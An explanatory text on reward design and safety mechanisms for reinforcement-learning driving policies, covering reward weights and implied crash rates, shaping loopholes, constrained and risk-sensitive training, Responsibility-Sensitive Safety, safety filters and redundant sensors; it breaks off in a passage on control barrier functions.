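$$r_t = w_p\,\Delta s_t - w_c\,c_t - w_\ell\,|e_t| - w_v\,v_t - w_j\,|j_t|$$

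where rₜ is the reward at step t and each w is a weight that the developers choose. The table explains the other symbols. Its examples come from five rewards that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compiled from research papers and from correspondence with their authors.

| Term | What it measures at each step | A published example |
|---|---|---|
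| Progress, Δs | Metres gained along the route | 1 point per metre |
| Collision, c | 1 if the car hits something, otherwise 0 | −100 for a vehicle or pedestrian, −50 for anything else |
| Lane keeping, e | Distance from the lane centre | −1 when the car is more than 2 metres off its route |
| Traffic rules, v | Number of rules broken | −10 for running a red light |
| Comfort, j | Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes | −0.1 for any step with acceleration |

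Only the proportions within one reward matter, and they can be surprising. The reward that deducted 10 points for running a red light deducted 50 both for a collision and for running out of time.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the reward in Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* because it contained only safety penalties, so a parked car could earn the highest possible return. Waymo's car moved because it also learned from human drivers. Adding a progress term to the reward addresses this problem, but it also determines how much progress would offset the penalty for a collision.

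### The crash rate that the weights imply

Take a reward of 1 point per metre and −10,000 per collision, and ignore the smaller terms. A parked car scores 0. A car that averages D metres between collisions scores D − 10,000 points for each collision, so driving beats standing still whenever collisions are more than 10 km apart. In general the break-even distance is

$$D^{*}=\frac{w_c}{w_p}$$

A taxi that drove 200 km a day and crashed every 11 km would have about 18 collisions a day, but it would still score higher under this reward than a taxi that stayed parked.

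Each avoided collision saves 10,000 points, so the policy will learn to avoid collisions when doing so loses little other reward, rather than settle at that crash rate. The break-even distance matters when there is no safe way to make progress, for example because of fog or a failed sensor. The car should then stop, but whether stopping earns the higher return depends on the reward weights.

Knox and colleagues, at Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, applied this test to published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway and a car that never moves. Seven reward functions gave the crash a higher return than the car that never moves, although one of the seven was for a racing game.

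The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 was among the seven. Knox and colleagues estimate that a completed 1 km drive scored 1,003, a crash halfway 501 and a parked car 0. The reward subtracted points for collision damage, which Knox and colleagues give on a scale of 0 to 1, but the weight was only 0.00002. Total damage therefore lowered the score by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Collisions lowered the score mainly by ending the drive, which forfeited the points for the remaining distance.

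The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash but still tolerated very frequent collisions. One, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing scores about 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit −1. If p is the proportion of attempts that succeed, attempting the crossing beats waiting when

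$$0.8\,p-10.1\,(1-p)>-1,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>0.835$$

About one attempt in six could therefore end in a crash. With a crossing of roughly 20 metres, that is one collision every 110 metres. The stricter reward allowed one every 1.02 km. By comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash once every 2,000 km.

The estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the gap is too large for different assumptions to close. All the papers are research from 2020 or earlier, so they do not describe the rewards in today's production cars.

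If a reward gives 1 point per metre, it would need a collision penalty of about 2 million points to rule out driving worse than the drunk teenagers'. A penalty that large makes the return extremely noisy, as the variance calculation for rare accidents showed. Knox and colleagues also acknowledge that an untrained policy crashes so often that a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small penalty that rises to its full value as the policy improves.

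### Eight checks on a reward

The comparisons with a parked car are two of the eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Developers can apply most of the eight without training a policy.

| Check | What reveals the problem | Failure indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving rather than a result | A flaw |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse gets the higher return | A flaw |
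| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more collisions than people would | A flaw |
| Learnable loophole | The policy earns points through behaviour that nobody wanted | A flaw |
| Missing attribute | The reward omits something important, such as the passengers' experience | A possible flaw |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same harm, such as collision damage and repair costs | A possible flaw |
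| Trial-and-error design | Developers adjusted the weights until their algorithm drove well | A possible flaw |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, step length or end conditions | A possible flaw |

Only one of the ten papers fully described its training problem. All eight groups that explained in correspondence how they chose their reward weights had used trial and error. Weights chosen this way suit the conditions they were tried in, so if the simulated sensors were always clean, nobody knows how a policy trained with those weights will behave in glare.

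### How reward shaping goes wrong

The most important results of a drive, such as reaching the destination, come at the end, so it is hard to tell during training which earlier actions contributed to them. Reward shaping adds rewards or penalties along the way to encourage behaviour that developers expect to help. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers, with examples including rewards for overtaking and penalties for leaving the lane centre. Such behaviour usually helps, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

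Shaping can also create loopholes. If a policy gains points for approaching its destination and loses none for moving away, it can collect points for ever by driving in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this. Developers give every state s a potential Φ(s), such as the remaining distance with a minus sign, and add to the reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

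for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole drive, these additions cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting point, so they do not change which policy is best. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

Jaeger and colleagues documented a loophole in the reward of Roach, an earlier reinforcement-learning policy for CARLA. The car was rewarded for matching a target speed, which was zero at a red light, so a car waiting at a red light received the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights stay red much longer than green. Early in training, the policy sometimes learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. In many training runs, the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green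 lights. In one recorded case, it slowed from 4 to 3 metres a second and accelerated again after passing the light.

The same reward caused a worse failure when Jaeger and colleagues increased the number of samples used for each update from 256 to 1,024. On many routes the policy learned not to drive, because a stationary car keeps its points for good position and orientation. Its driving score, the percentage of the route completed with deductions for infractions, fell from 34 to 2.

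### What the reward teaches about conflicting sensors

A training program usually computes the reward from the simulator's true state. For example, one of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined set the target speed using exact information about obstacles and traffic lights that the policy did not receive. This helps when sensors conflict, because the reward remains correct even when the readings are wrong. If glare hides a stopped lorry from the simulated camera and the car hits it, the policy is penalised for the collision and can learn to be more careful in glare.

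But no choice of reward weights can teach this lesson unless the simulator produces the glare. The simulator also has to model the consequences correctly. If it generates clouds of steam that trigger the lidar but never puts a person inside one, braking for steam always lowers the reward, and the policy learns to drive through whatever only the lidar detects.

Recorded drives don't include the true state of the scene. Developers have to reconstruct it from sensor data, so the reward can't account for an object that every sensor missed. Less serious errors also cause problems. When Jaeger and colleagues adapted their reward to nuPlan, which uses recorded city traffic, they dropped the penalties for running red lights and stop signs because the human drivers in the recordings regularly appeared to run them, partly due to labelling errors.

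The progress and comfort terms affect how much evidence of an obstacle the policy needs before it brakes. At 50 km/h, a needless stop that delays the car by ten seconds loses about 140 metres of progress, or 140 points at 1 point per metre. With a collision penalty of 10,000 points, the threshold formula gives 140/10,140, so braking is worthwhile when the probability of an obstacle exceeds 1.4 per cent. A comfort penalty of 100 points for hard braking raises that threshold to 2.3 per cent. If the conflicting readings imply a 2 per cent chance of an obstacle, adding the comfort term therefore changes the better action from braking to driving on.

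A driving reward needs some penalty for needless braking, but the right weight for that penalty may differ between clear weather and fog. A reward with fixed weights uses the same one in both. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this dependence on weather and other context among the main difficulties of designing a driving reward, along with conflicts between objectives.

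### A simpler reward with more training

Jaeger and colleagues, at the University of Tübingen, responded to the problems of shaping by rewarding only route completion. Their reward for CaRL, the policy they trained with it, is

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_t^{(i)}-T$$

At each step, the car earns RCₜ points, the percentage of the route it completes in that step. Each factor p lies between 0 and 1 and reduces those points for speeding, driving off-centre, uncomfortable manoeuvres or coming within a second of a predicted collision. An actual collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts one point, T. Because the car earns points only for progress, it earns nothing while waiting at a light, and a full route is worth at most 100 points.

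With 256 samples per update, the simple reward produced a driving score of 21, against 34 for Roach's reward. With 1,024 samples, it produced 38. After further changes and 300 million training steps, CaRL scored 64 on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes with staged hazards. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and an imitation-trained planner scored 62. CaRL collided with vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. A rule-based planner scored highest, at 73, but it had advance information about which hazard was coming. On nuPlan, in traffic that reacts to the car, CaRL scored 90.6, which was higher than the imitation-trained planners but lower than a rule-based planner's 92.1.

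CaRL's reward nevertheless fails Knox and colleagues' comparison between a crash and a parked car, because the crash can score higher. On a 1 km training route, a car that crashes halfway can score 49, while a parked car scores 0. Any policy that averages more than 10 metres before it crashes scores better than standing still. Jaeger and colleagues kept the collision penalty small so that, early in training, the policy would not lose points for starting to drive. CaRL still learned to avoid most collisions, because a car that crashes forfeits the points for the rest of the route. This deterrent weakens as the car nears the end: without discounting, a collision loses about 101 points at the start of the route and about 2 points 10 metres before the end.

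The nuPlan version also shows how a comfort term affects an emergency stop. Each drive lasts 15 seconds and is worth up to 100 points, 40 for progress and 60 for continuing without a collision. Each of six comfort limits, when exceeded, removes a twelfth of the progress points for the rest of the drive. Braking harder than about 4 metres per second squared exceeds one limit, and a sudden stop would probably exceed two more, for jerk. At the start of a drive, such a stop would lose the policy 10 points and a collision would lose it about 100. If discounting and the lost distance are ignored, hard braking is worthwhile only when the chance of a collision is above roughly 10 per cent. Gentle braking has no comfort penalty, so the reward favours slowing down early.

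These results show that a simple reward can train a better policy than a heavily shaped one, at least with enough data. They provide no evidence about sensor conflict, because CaRL received an overhead picture drawn from the simulator's true state. Jaeger and colleagues also say that transfer to real cars has not yet been demonstrated.

### Rewarding distance and certainty

Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward the policy at every step. If a reward penalises only collisions, a pass with 20 centimetres to spare scores the same as one with two metres. Their reward penalises the policy as soon as another road user comes within a set distance, so it can learn from near misses. The weights are 0.4 for safety, 0.3 for progress, 0.15 for comfort and 0.15 for certainty, a term that rewards the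 policy for being in situations it can observe well.

Uddin and colleagues, at Shenzhen University, trained the policy in CARLA in heavy rain and fog at night, then tested it in other simulated towns. When they replaced the dense reward with one based only on events such as collisions, the collision rate rose from 0.006 to 0.009 per kilometre and the driving score in one town fell from 214 to 196. Driving scores usually have a maximum of 100, so these are not comparable with CaRL's. Raising the progress weight from 0.3 to 0.5 increased route completion by 2.1 per cent but added 0.002 collisions per kilometre, a large increase on such a low rate. It takes thousands of kilometres of testing to establish differences this small.

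The comparison changed the whole dense reward at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the certainty term. In principle, that term could train the policy to keep a better view, for example by not following a lorry too closely. However, the certainty estimate can be wrong, and the policy could still receive the full certainty reward when a camera has frozen.

### Learning the reward from people's preferences

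Instead of choosing weights, developers can show people pairs of recorded drives and ask which is better. A network then learns a score R for each drive so that its predictions match the answers, commonly with the formula

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If drive A scores 2 points more than drive B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88 per cent. The policy then trains on the learned score. This could capture qualities that are hard to write as formulas, such as whether braking feels late to a passenger. Knox and colleagues object that developers have no obvious way to verify a learned reward without already knowing the correct one, and that trusting it blindly is unacceptable in driving. Their checks would still help developers test, for example, whether the learned reward ranks crashing above staying parked.

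When sensors conflict over an obstacle, human judges watching a replay may see that it was only steam and prefer the car that drove straight through. But the car that slowed down made the better decision with the readings it had. Judges would need to see those readings and evaluate the decision without knowing the outcome.

There is still little evidence that preference training improves driving. *DriveDPO* (2025) fine-tuned a driving policy on preferences between paths and compared it with the same policy before fine-tuning. In the scenes it presents, the fine-tuned policy slowed earlier and responded better to pedestrians crossing and to sudden braking ahead. A few selected scenes cannot show how often the policy improved, and the comparison does not test whether human judges would provide good preferences.

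### Tesla's rewards for hard cases

In the April 2026 release notes for version 14.3 of FSD (Supervised), reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), Tesla says it improved the handling of small animals by concentrating reinforcement learning on harder examples and "adding rewards for better proactive safety". Tesla also attributes better responses to traffic lights at complex intersections to hard examples from its customers' cars.

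The notes do not define "proactive safety" or report a test of either change. The only performance figure they give is a 20 per cent faster reaction time, which Tesla attributes to rewritten software for running the network rather than to the reward. EVXL's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) v14.3 Arrives With a Rewritten AI Compiler* (2026) calls the figure unverified, and the French technology site Clubic points out that Tesla does not say which earlier version it used for the comparison.

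Adding hard cases strengthens the weak training signal from rare events, but it can make obstacles more common in training than on the road. In the earlier example with a normal camera, when only the lidar detected an obstacle, there was a 1 per cent chance that it was real. If obstacles were present at one moment in ten during training, instead of one in a thousand, the same readings would mean a 52 per cent chance. A policy trained on that mixture would brake for many false alarms on the road unless developers corrected for the difference.

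Tesla also works to reduce unnecessary braking. Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics* lists "fewer false slowdowns" as a comfort improvement in version 14.3 Lite, the October 2026 release for cars with an older computer. Tesla trained that version's smaller network to copy the newer one, and says this gives the older cars the benefits of reinforcement learning. A lower count of false slowdowns is informative only alongside a count of missed hazards, as NHTSA's questions to Tesla imply.

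### Whether weights can replace a hard limit

In a weighted sum, enough progress can compensate for any finite penalty. If the reward is 1 point per metre and −10,000 per collision, a one-in-a-thousand collision risk increases the expected reward whenever it gains the car more than 10 metres. Critics argue that no set of weights can fix this and that safety should be a limit, such as a maximum collision rate, within which the policy may pursue progress. Knox and colleagues likewise question whether a sum is the right form, since a successful drive must both reach its destination and avoid a collision. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) distinguishes two ways to impose such limits, by filtering unsafe actions while the car drives or by including safety conditions in training.

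Defenders of weights can reply that every moving car has some risk of a collision, so a limit of zero would keep it parked. Any other limit also accepts some harm in exchange for travel, as governments do openly. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million when weighing the costs and benefits of its decisions. The mathematics also supports the reply. Let G be the progress on a drive, K the number of collisions and δ the highest acceptable average of K. Maximising average progress within that limit leads to the expression

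$$\mathbb{E}[G]-\lambda\bigl(\mathbb{E}[K]-\delta\bigr)$$

in which λ acts as a collision penalty. Under standard conditions, there is a value of λ for which the best policy within the limit also maximises the weighted sum. The practical advantage of the limit is that developers choose an acceptable collision rate, and training finds the penalty that goes with it.

Good average performance in training does not guarantee a safe response to an unfamiliar combination of sensor readings, though the reply is convincing about averages. A check that runs in the car can block a dangerous command even when the situation is new to the policy. This is the better argument for a hard limit, and it applies however carefully developers choose the reward weights.

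The check still relies on the same sensors, so engineers must set a probability above which the car has to treat a possible obstacle as real. They again have to weigh collisions against needless stops, but they can state this probability explicitly and test it.

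## Constraints and safety checks around the policy

Developers have three methods for limiting what a driving policy does to increase its reward. Constrained training raises the total reward while keeping the expected harm from accidents below a limit. Risk-sensitive training evaluates an action by its worst outcomes instead of its average outcome. These two methods change the policy itself, while a safety filter runs beside it in the car, checks each proposed action, and replaces any that fail.

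### A limit on expected cost

In constrained training, the program computes a cost at each step as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If J(π) is the policy's expected return and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the aim is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where d is the limit. Most methods turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, as in the expression at the end of the previous section. This weight is called the Lagrange multiplier. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and correcting λ with the policy fixed. A simple correction is

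$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\bigr)$$

where Ĵ_C is the cost measured over recent drives and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the limit is one collision in 100 drives, the policy collides in five, and η is 1,000. Each round then adds 40 to λ, so collisions count for more in the next policy update. If the rate later drops to one collision in 200 drives, λ falls by 5 a round and the policy can drive a little faster again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual arrangement, in which one critic estimates future reward and another estimates future cost.

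The limit applies to the average drive, so a policy can meet it and still behave very badly in rare conditions. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10,000 drives and a certain sensor conflict arises in one drive in 20,000. If the policy crashes every time the conflict arises, those crashes use only half the allowance. The limit also doesn't cover conditions outside training, such as the lidar noise that made Keswani and Bhattacharyya's constrained policy fail.

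A single multiplier for all situations also tends to make the policy too cautious where the road is safe and leave it unsafe where the road is hazardous, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some methods therefore train a network to give a different multiplier for each state. In the motion planner of *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the multiplier is zero wherever the constraint has no effect.

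### The average of the worst outcomes

Suppose that continuing past a doubtful obstacle earns 10 points in 99 per cent of cases and loses 500 in the other 1 per cent, while braking always earns 4. Continuing has the higher average reward, 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours it.

Risk-sensitive training commonly uses the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average return over the worst share β of outcomes:

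$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^{\beta}F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here Z is the return, and F⁻¹(τ) is the return that separates the worst share τ of outcomes from the rest. Of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes from continuing, a fifth are crashes and the rest earn 10 points, so the average is (−500 + 4 × 10)/5 = −92. The average for braking is still 4, so braking scores higher.

The exact share matters little here, because braking scores higher than continuing for any β below 85 per cent. But the method still accepts some small risks. If the chance of a crash falls to one in 10,000, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes from continuing average about 9 points, and continuing again scores higher than braking.

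To calculate such an average, the critic has to predict the whole spread of returns, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, trained five critics, each predicting 32 points of the distribution, and optimised the average of the worst quarter. In their tests, a smaller share (β) generally reduced violations, but a very small one made the car freeze in ordinary traffic.

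With 32 evenly spaced points, the lowest represents the return at the 1.6th percentile. In the example, that return is 10, so even a critic that fitted all 32 points exactly would not represent the crash. Using more points would help, but not with a sensor fault that never occurs in training.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for a safety filter, published by the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It applies to any driving policy, learned or hand-written. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* bases RSS on five principles: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if possible without causing another.

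The rule about hitting someone from behind rests on a minimum following distance. It covers the case where the car in front suddenly brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating and takes a moment to respond:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The response time is ρ, and a_acc is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

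Take two cars at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 5 for the rear car and 8 for the front one. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and 44.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres before it stops. The minimum distance is 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29.4 metres. It depends heavily on the assumptions:

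| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 29.4 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 34.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| Rear car needs 1 second to respond | 44.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 54.4 m |

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate up to the permitted limit during the response time, but must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops, it must stay stopped while the gap remains unsafe. A filter enforces this by overriding any policy command that would break the rule.

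The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap, which must become unsafe before a collision can happen. At that moment, the gap is still just long enough for the worst case, so a car that responds properly either stops in time or regains a safe gap. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. With several vehicles nearby, each one sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all.

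RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a collision, provided the assumptions hold. The car can still be hit. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, it cannot stop another car from swerving into it. Stricter assumptions cover more cases but make the car drive more cautiously. The paper argues that regulators should set the values used in the assumptions, because these define what one driver may expect of another.

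### A worst-case check in Karlsruhe

In 2021, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology combined a filter with risk-sensitive training in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*. Their simulated car had to cross or merge at intersections where obstacles hid part of the traffic. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy chose whether to increase, reduce or maintain the car's acceleration.

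Before the car carried out a choice, a verification layer simulated the next step under pessimistic assumptions:

- A hidden vehicle is driving at top speed from the nearest point that the car cannot observe.
- Each visible vehicle on a crossing lane is accelerating to top speed, and the measurements of its distance and speed are both wrong by three standard deviations.
- The vehicle ahead has measurement errors of the same size and is braking to a stop.

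The layer approved the choice if the car could still stop before the crossing point or clear it with time to spare. Otherwise it substituted an emergency manoeuvre. In training, the policy gained one point for reaching its goal and lost one for each intervention, so it learned to avoid situations where the layer would have to intervene. Training also varied the share β of worst outcomes from run to run. The finished network took β as an input, which let the researchers adjust its caution without retraining.

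Kamran and colleagues compared the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy and with a rule that always took the fastest action the layer allowed. The table gives results for traffic in which 30 per cent of the other drivers would yield. The intervention score is the sum of the squared jerk of the emergency manoeuvres divided by the number of runs, so a lower score means a smoother ride.

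| Policy | Crossing time, exact readings | Intervention score | Crossing time, 2 m distance noise | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest approved action | 7.7 s | 84 | 7.8 s | 92 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 20.0 s | 11 | 21.4 s | 14 |
| Risk-sensitive, set for speed | 9.8 s | 25 | 8.8 s | 43 |
| Risk-sensitive, set for comfort | 11.7 s | 10 | 11.1 s | 26 |

The risk-sensitive policy crossed much faster than the ordinary one and needed far fewer interventions than the rule. The researchers tried ten settings and reported the best one for each measure, so these results somewhat overstate its performance. When they raised the distance noise from the 1 metre used in training to 5 metres, the risk-sensitive policy needed more interventions, though a more cautious setting reduced them.

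No policy collided in the 30 benchmark scenarios, not even the crude rule, so the safety came from the layer, while training made the ride quicker or smoother. Thirty runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 10 per cent, so the case for the layer rests more on its worst-case reasoning than on the test.

That reasoning held in the simulator partly because the simulator cut off its random measurement errors at three standard deviations, the same limit the layer assumed. If the errors followed a full bell curve, one reading in 370 would exceed the limit, or about one every two minutes for each measured distance. Many of these would do no harm because the other assumptions are so pessimistic. A more serious gap is that the worst cases include a vehicle hidden behind an obstacle but not one in plain view that the sensors miss.

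### Waymo's validation layer

In its August 2026 account, Waymo says its driverless taxis have an independent onboard validation layer, a separate AI-based system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo calls this design non-negotiable for driverless service at scale because it is hard to understand how a single network that turns pixels into steering commands reaches its decisions.

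Waymo's own description of the layer includes no test results, so an outsider cannot tell from it how often the layer intervenes, how many dangerous paths it lets through or how many safe ones it blocks. Waymo also does not say there whether the layer uses the same estimate of the road as the rest of the system, which matters a great deal when sensors conflict.

The layer also incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Kamran and colleagues argue instead that a checker must be easy to verify and should therefore include no deep neural networks. A learned checker may recognise dangers that no engineer specified, such as a driver about to run a red light, but its errors are as hard to predict as the policy's. Waymo's hard limits could avoid this weakness if ordinary code enforces them regardless of what the learned parts output, but the company does not explain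 how the limits and the learned parts interact.

### What the guarantee assumes

The argument that a filter keeps a car safe has three premises:

1. **The filter is correct.** Its rules prevent the collisions they are meant to prevent, and the software carries them out without errors.
2. **Its model of motion holds.** The car brakes as hard as the filter expects, and other road users stay within the assumed limits.
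3. **Its picture of the road is right.** The filter has the true positions and speeds of everything that matters.

If all three hold, the car will not cause a collision of the kind the rules cover. The probability that the guarantee fails is therefore no greater than the sum

$$P(\text{filter wrong})+P(\text{motion model wrong})+P(\text{picture wrong})$$

The main attraction of a filter is that engineers can check a rule as short as the following-distance formula. They can prove the formula, read every line of the code and test it on millions of inputs, which gives them good grounds for believing that the filter is correct.

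The model of motion is less certain. With worn tyres, the car in the earlier example might brake at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. It would then need 40.4 metres, and a filter that enforced 29.4 metres would leave it 11 metres short in the worst case. Developers can measure braking on different surfaces and choose a cautious value, but the car still has to detect ice before it can use the right value.

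When sensors conflict, the filter can no longer assume that its picture of the road is right. If the camera puts the car ahead at 40 metres and the lidar puts it at 25, the gap is safe by the camera's reading but unsafe by the lidar's, and the formula cannot determine which distance to use. Errors in speed also change the required distance. If the front car is travelling at 15 metres a second but the filter uses 20, it calculates a required distance of 29.4 metres instead of 40.3.

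A missing object is worse than a wrong distance. Suppose only the lidar detects a stationary lorry, and the fusion software discards it as a false return. The policy then proposes to drive on, and the filter checks this proposal against a model of the road that contains no lorry, finds no unsafe gap and approves it. The safety proof is still logically valid, but it doesn't apply to the actual road because it assumes the lorry isn't there.

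Some perception errors do less damage than others. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, suggests adding distance to allow for small sensor errors. It also points out that when an object's classification keeps changing, the filter can use the worst reasonable assumption for every label. In Tempe, that would have meant allowing for a pedestrian crossing the road while the software alternated between "vehicle" and "unknown object". However, a larger margin doesn't help when the perception system misses an object entirely.

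### Separate sensors for the checker

One possible fix is to give the safety filter its own sensors and perception software. For example, the policy might drive by cameras while the filter uses radar and lidar. If the cameras miss a lorry, the filter can still detect it and brake. Keeping the two systems separate also exposes disagreements that a fusion network would otherwise hide, and engineers can decide in advance that the vehicle will act on whichever system detects danger.

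The Intel paper estimates that a human driver crashes 2 times in 100,000 hours. It calculates that if a camera channel and a radar-and-lidar channel each fail that often, and their failures are independent, both fail together only 4 times in 10 billion hours, which is 50,000 times less often than a human driver crashes.

The calculation's result depends almost entirely on the two channels failing independently. If 1% of a channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, the two fail together about twice in 10 million hours, or 500 times as often as the calculation predicts. Improving each channel's performance at its own task would not help unless it also removed the shared causes.

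*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* allows for some dependence between channels. It assumes that if each channel misses a danger with probability p, two channels both miss it with probability at most cp², where c is 1 for independent channels. It argues that c is small even for cameras and lidar in fog, because they make different kinds of mistake: the camera misses real objects, while the lidar mistakes droplets for objects. This is plausible for light fog, but thick fog also weakens the lidar's returns from real objects, so both sensors can miss the same car.

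The nuScenes figures from Cao and colleagues put c at about 1.5, or 1.8 within 10 metres. These low values come from detectors that missed a large share of all objects. In the calculation with one shared failure in a hundred, c is 500. Shared causes matter more as independent failures become rarer, so a value of c measured on common misses cannot be assumed to hold for rare ones.

The two channels can share errors for many reasons:

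- Spray, mud or a heavy knock can affect several sensors at once.
- A common power supply, clock or position estimate can fail for both.
- Both networks may have learned from the same labelled recordings and lack the same unusual object.
- A map error reaches both channels if both use the map.
- The engineers may have left the same hazard out of both designs, such as a person underneath the car.

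Independence would also greatly reduce the driving needed for testing. The Mobileye paper estimates that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could replace a billion, because engineers could test each channel on its own. But separate tests cannot reveal a failure that the channels share. To show that both fail together less than once in a billion hours, developers would need either a billion hours of driving with both channels or strong engineering evidence against each common cause of failure.

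The rule for combining the channels also matters, because a car that brakes whenever either channel signals danger will stop for false alarms from both. The table assumes that each channel misses a danger once in 10,000 hours and gives a false alarm once in 100 hours. It also assumes that errors are independent, and it counts two errors in the same hour as coinciding.

| Arrangement | Hours between missed dangers | Hours between false stops |
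|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10,000 | 100 |
| Two channels, either can brake | 100 million | 50 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Three channels, majority decides | 33 million | 3,300 |

The Mobileye paper proposes the majority rule, which reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. The rule requires three channels that can each detect danger on their own, but cameras, lidar and radar differ in how well they do this. If radar filtered out a stationary lorry as background and a dark camera image failed to show it, the lidar would be outvoted two to one, even if it detected the lorry clearly.

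Separate sensors are still useful. They turn some otherwise undetected errors into visible disagreements, and if either channel can brake, the car needs only one working channel to avoid a danger. However, developers cannot justify a safety figure obtained by multiplying the channels' failure rates unless they have evidence about shared failures at the rates relevant to that figure.

### What needless stops cost

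The Intel paper plays down false alarms because needless braking causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but it also says that human drivers often follow too closely. The Mobileye paper is more careful and counts a ghost (a detection of something that isn't there) as dangerous when it makes the car brake hard at high speed with another car behind.

Suppose the car is travelling at 72 km/h and another car follows 20 metres behind, a gap of one second. The filter reacts to a cloud of steam by braking at 8 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the cars collide at a relative speed of about 46 km/h. If the filter brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the gap never falls below about 14 metres. A filter should therefore brake gently while it has room and save full force for an obstacle it cannot otherwise avoid. The Mobileye paper adds that a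 degraded sensor should make the car slow down early, so that a later emergency stop happens at low speed.

A filter can also keep the car from making progress. Lecerf (2022) describes this in *Robust Learning for Autonomous Agents in Stochastic Environments* as the freezing robot problem, in which a robot tries so hard to reduce risk that it does nothing. A car that freezes halfway across a junction is a hazard. One answer is to train alternatives in advance. *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, by Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues, describes two policies trained for a simulated left turn. One turns ahead of the oncoming cars, and the other slows down and passes between them, which may be safer when their positions are uncertain.

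Li and colleagues measured the freezing effect at simulated intersections without traffic lights. Their filter used a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the car is outside a safety margin around another vehicle. They took the squared distance between the two minus the squared margin. In its simplest form, the filter allows h to shrink by no more than a fixed share κ at each step:

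$$h_{k+1}\ge(1-\kappa)\,h_k$$

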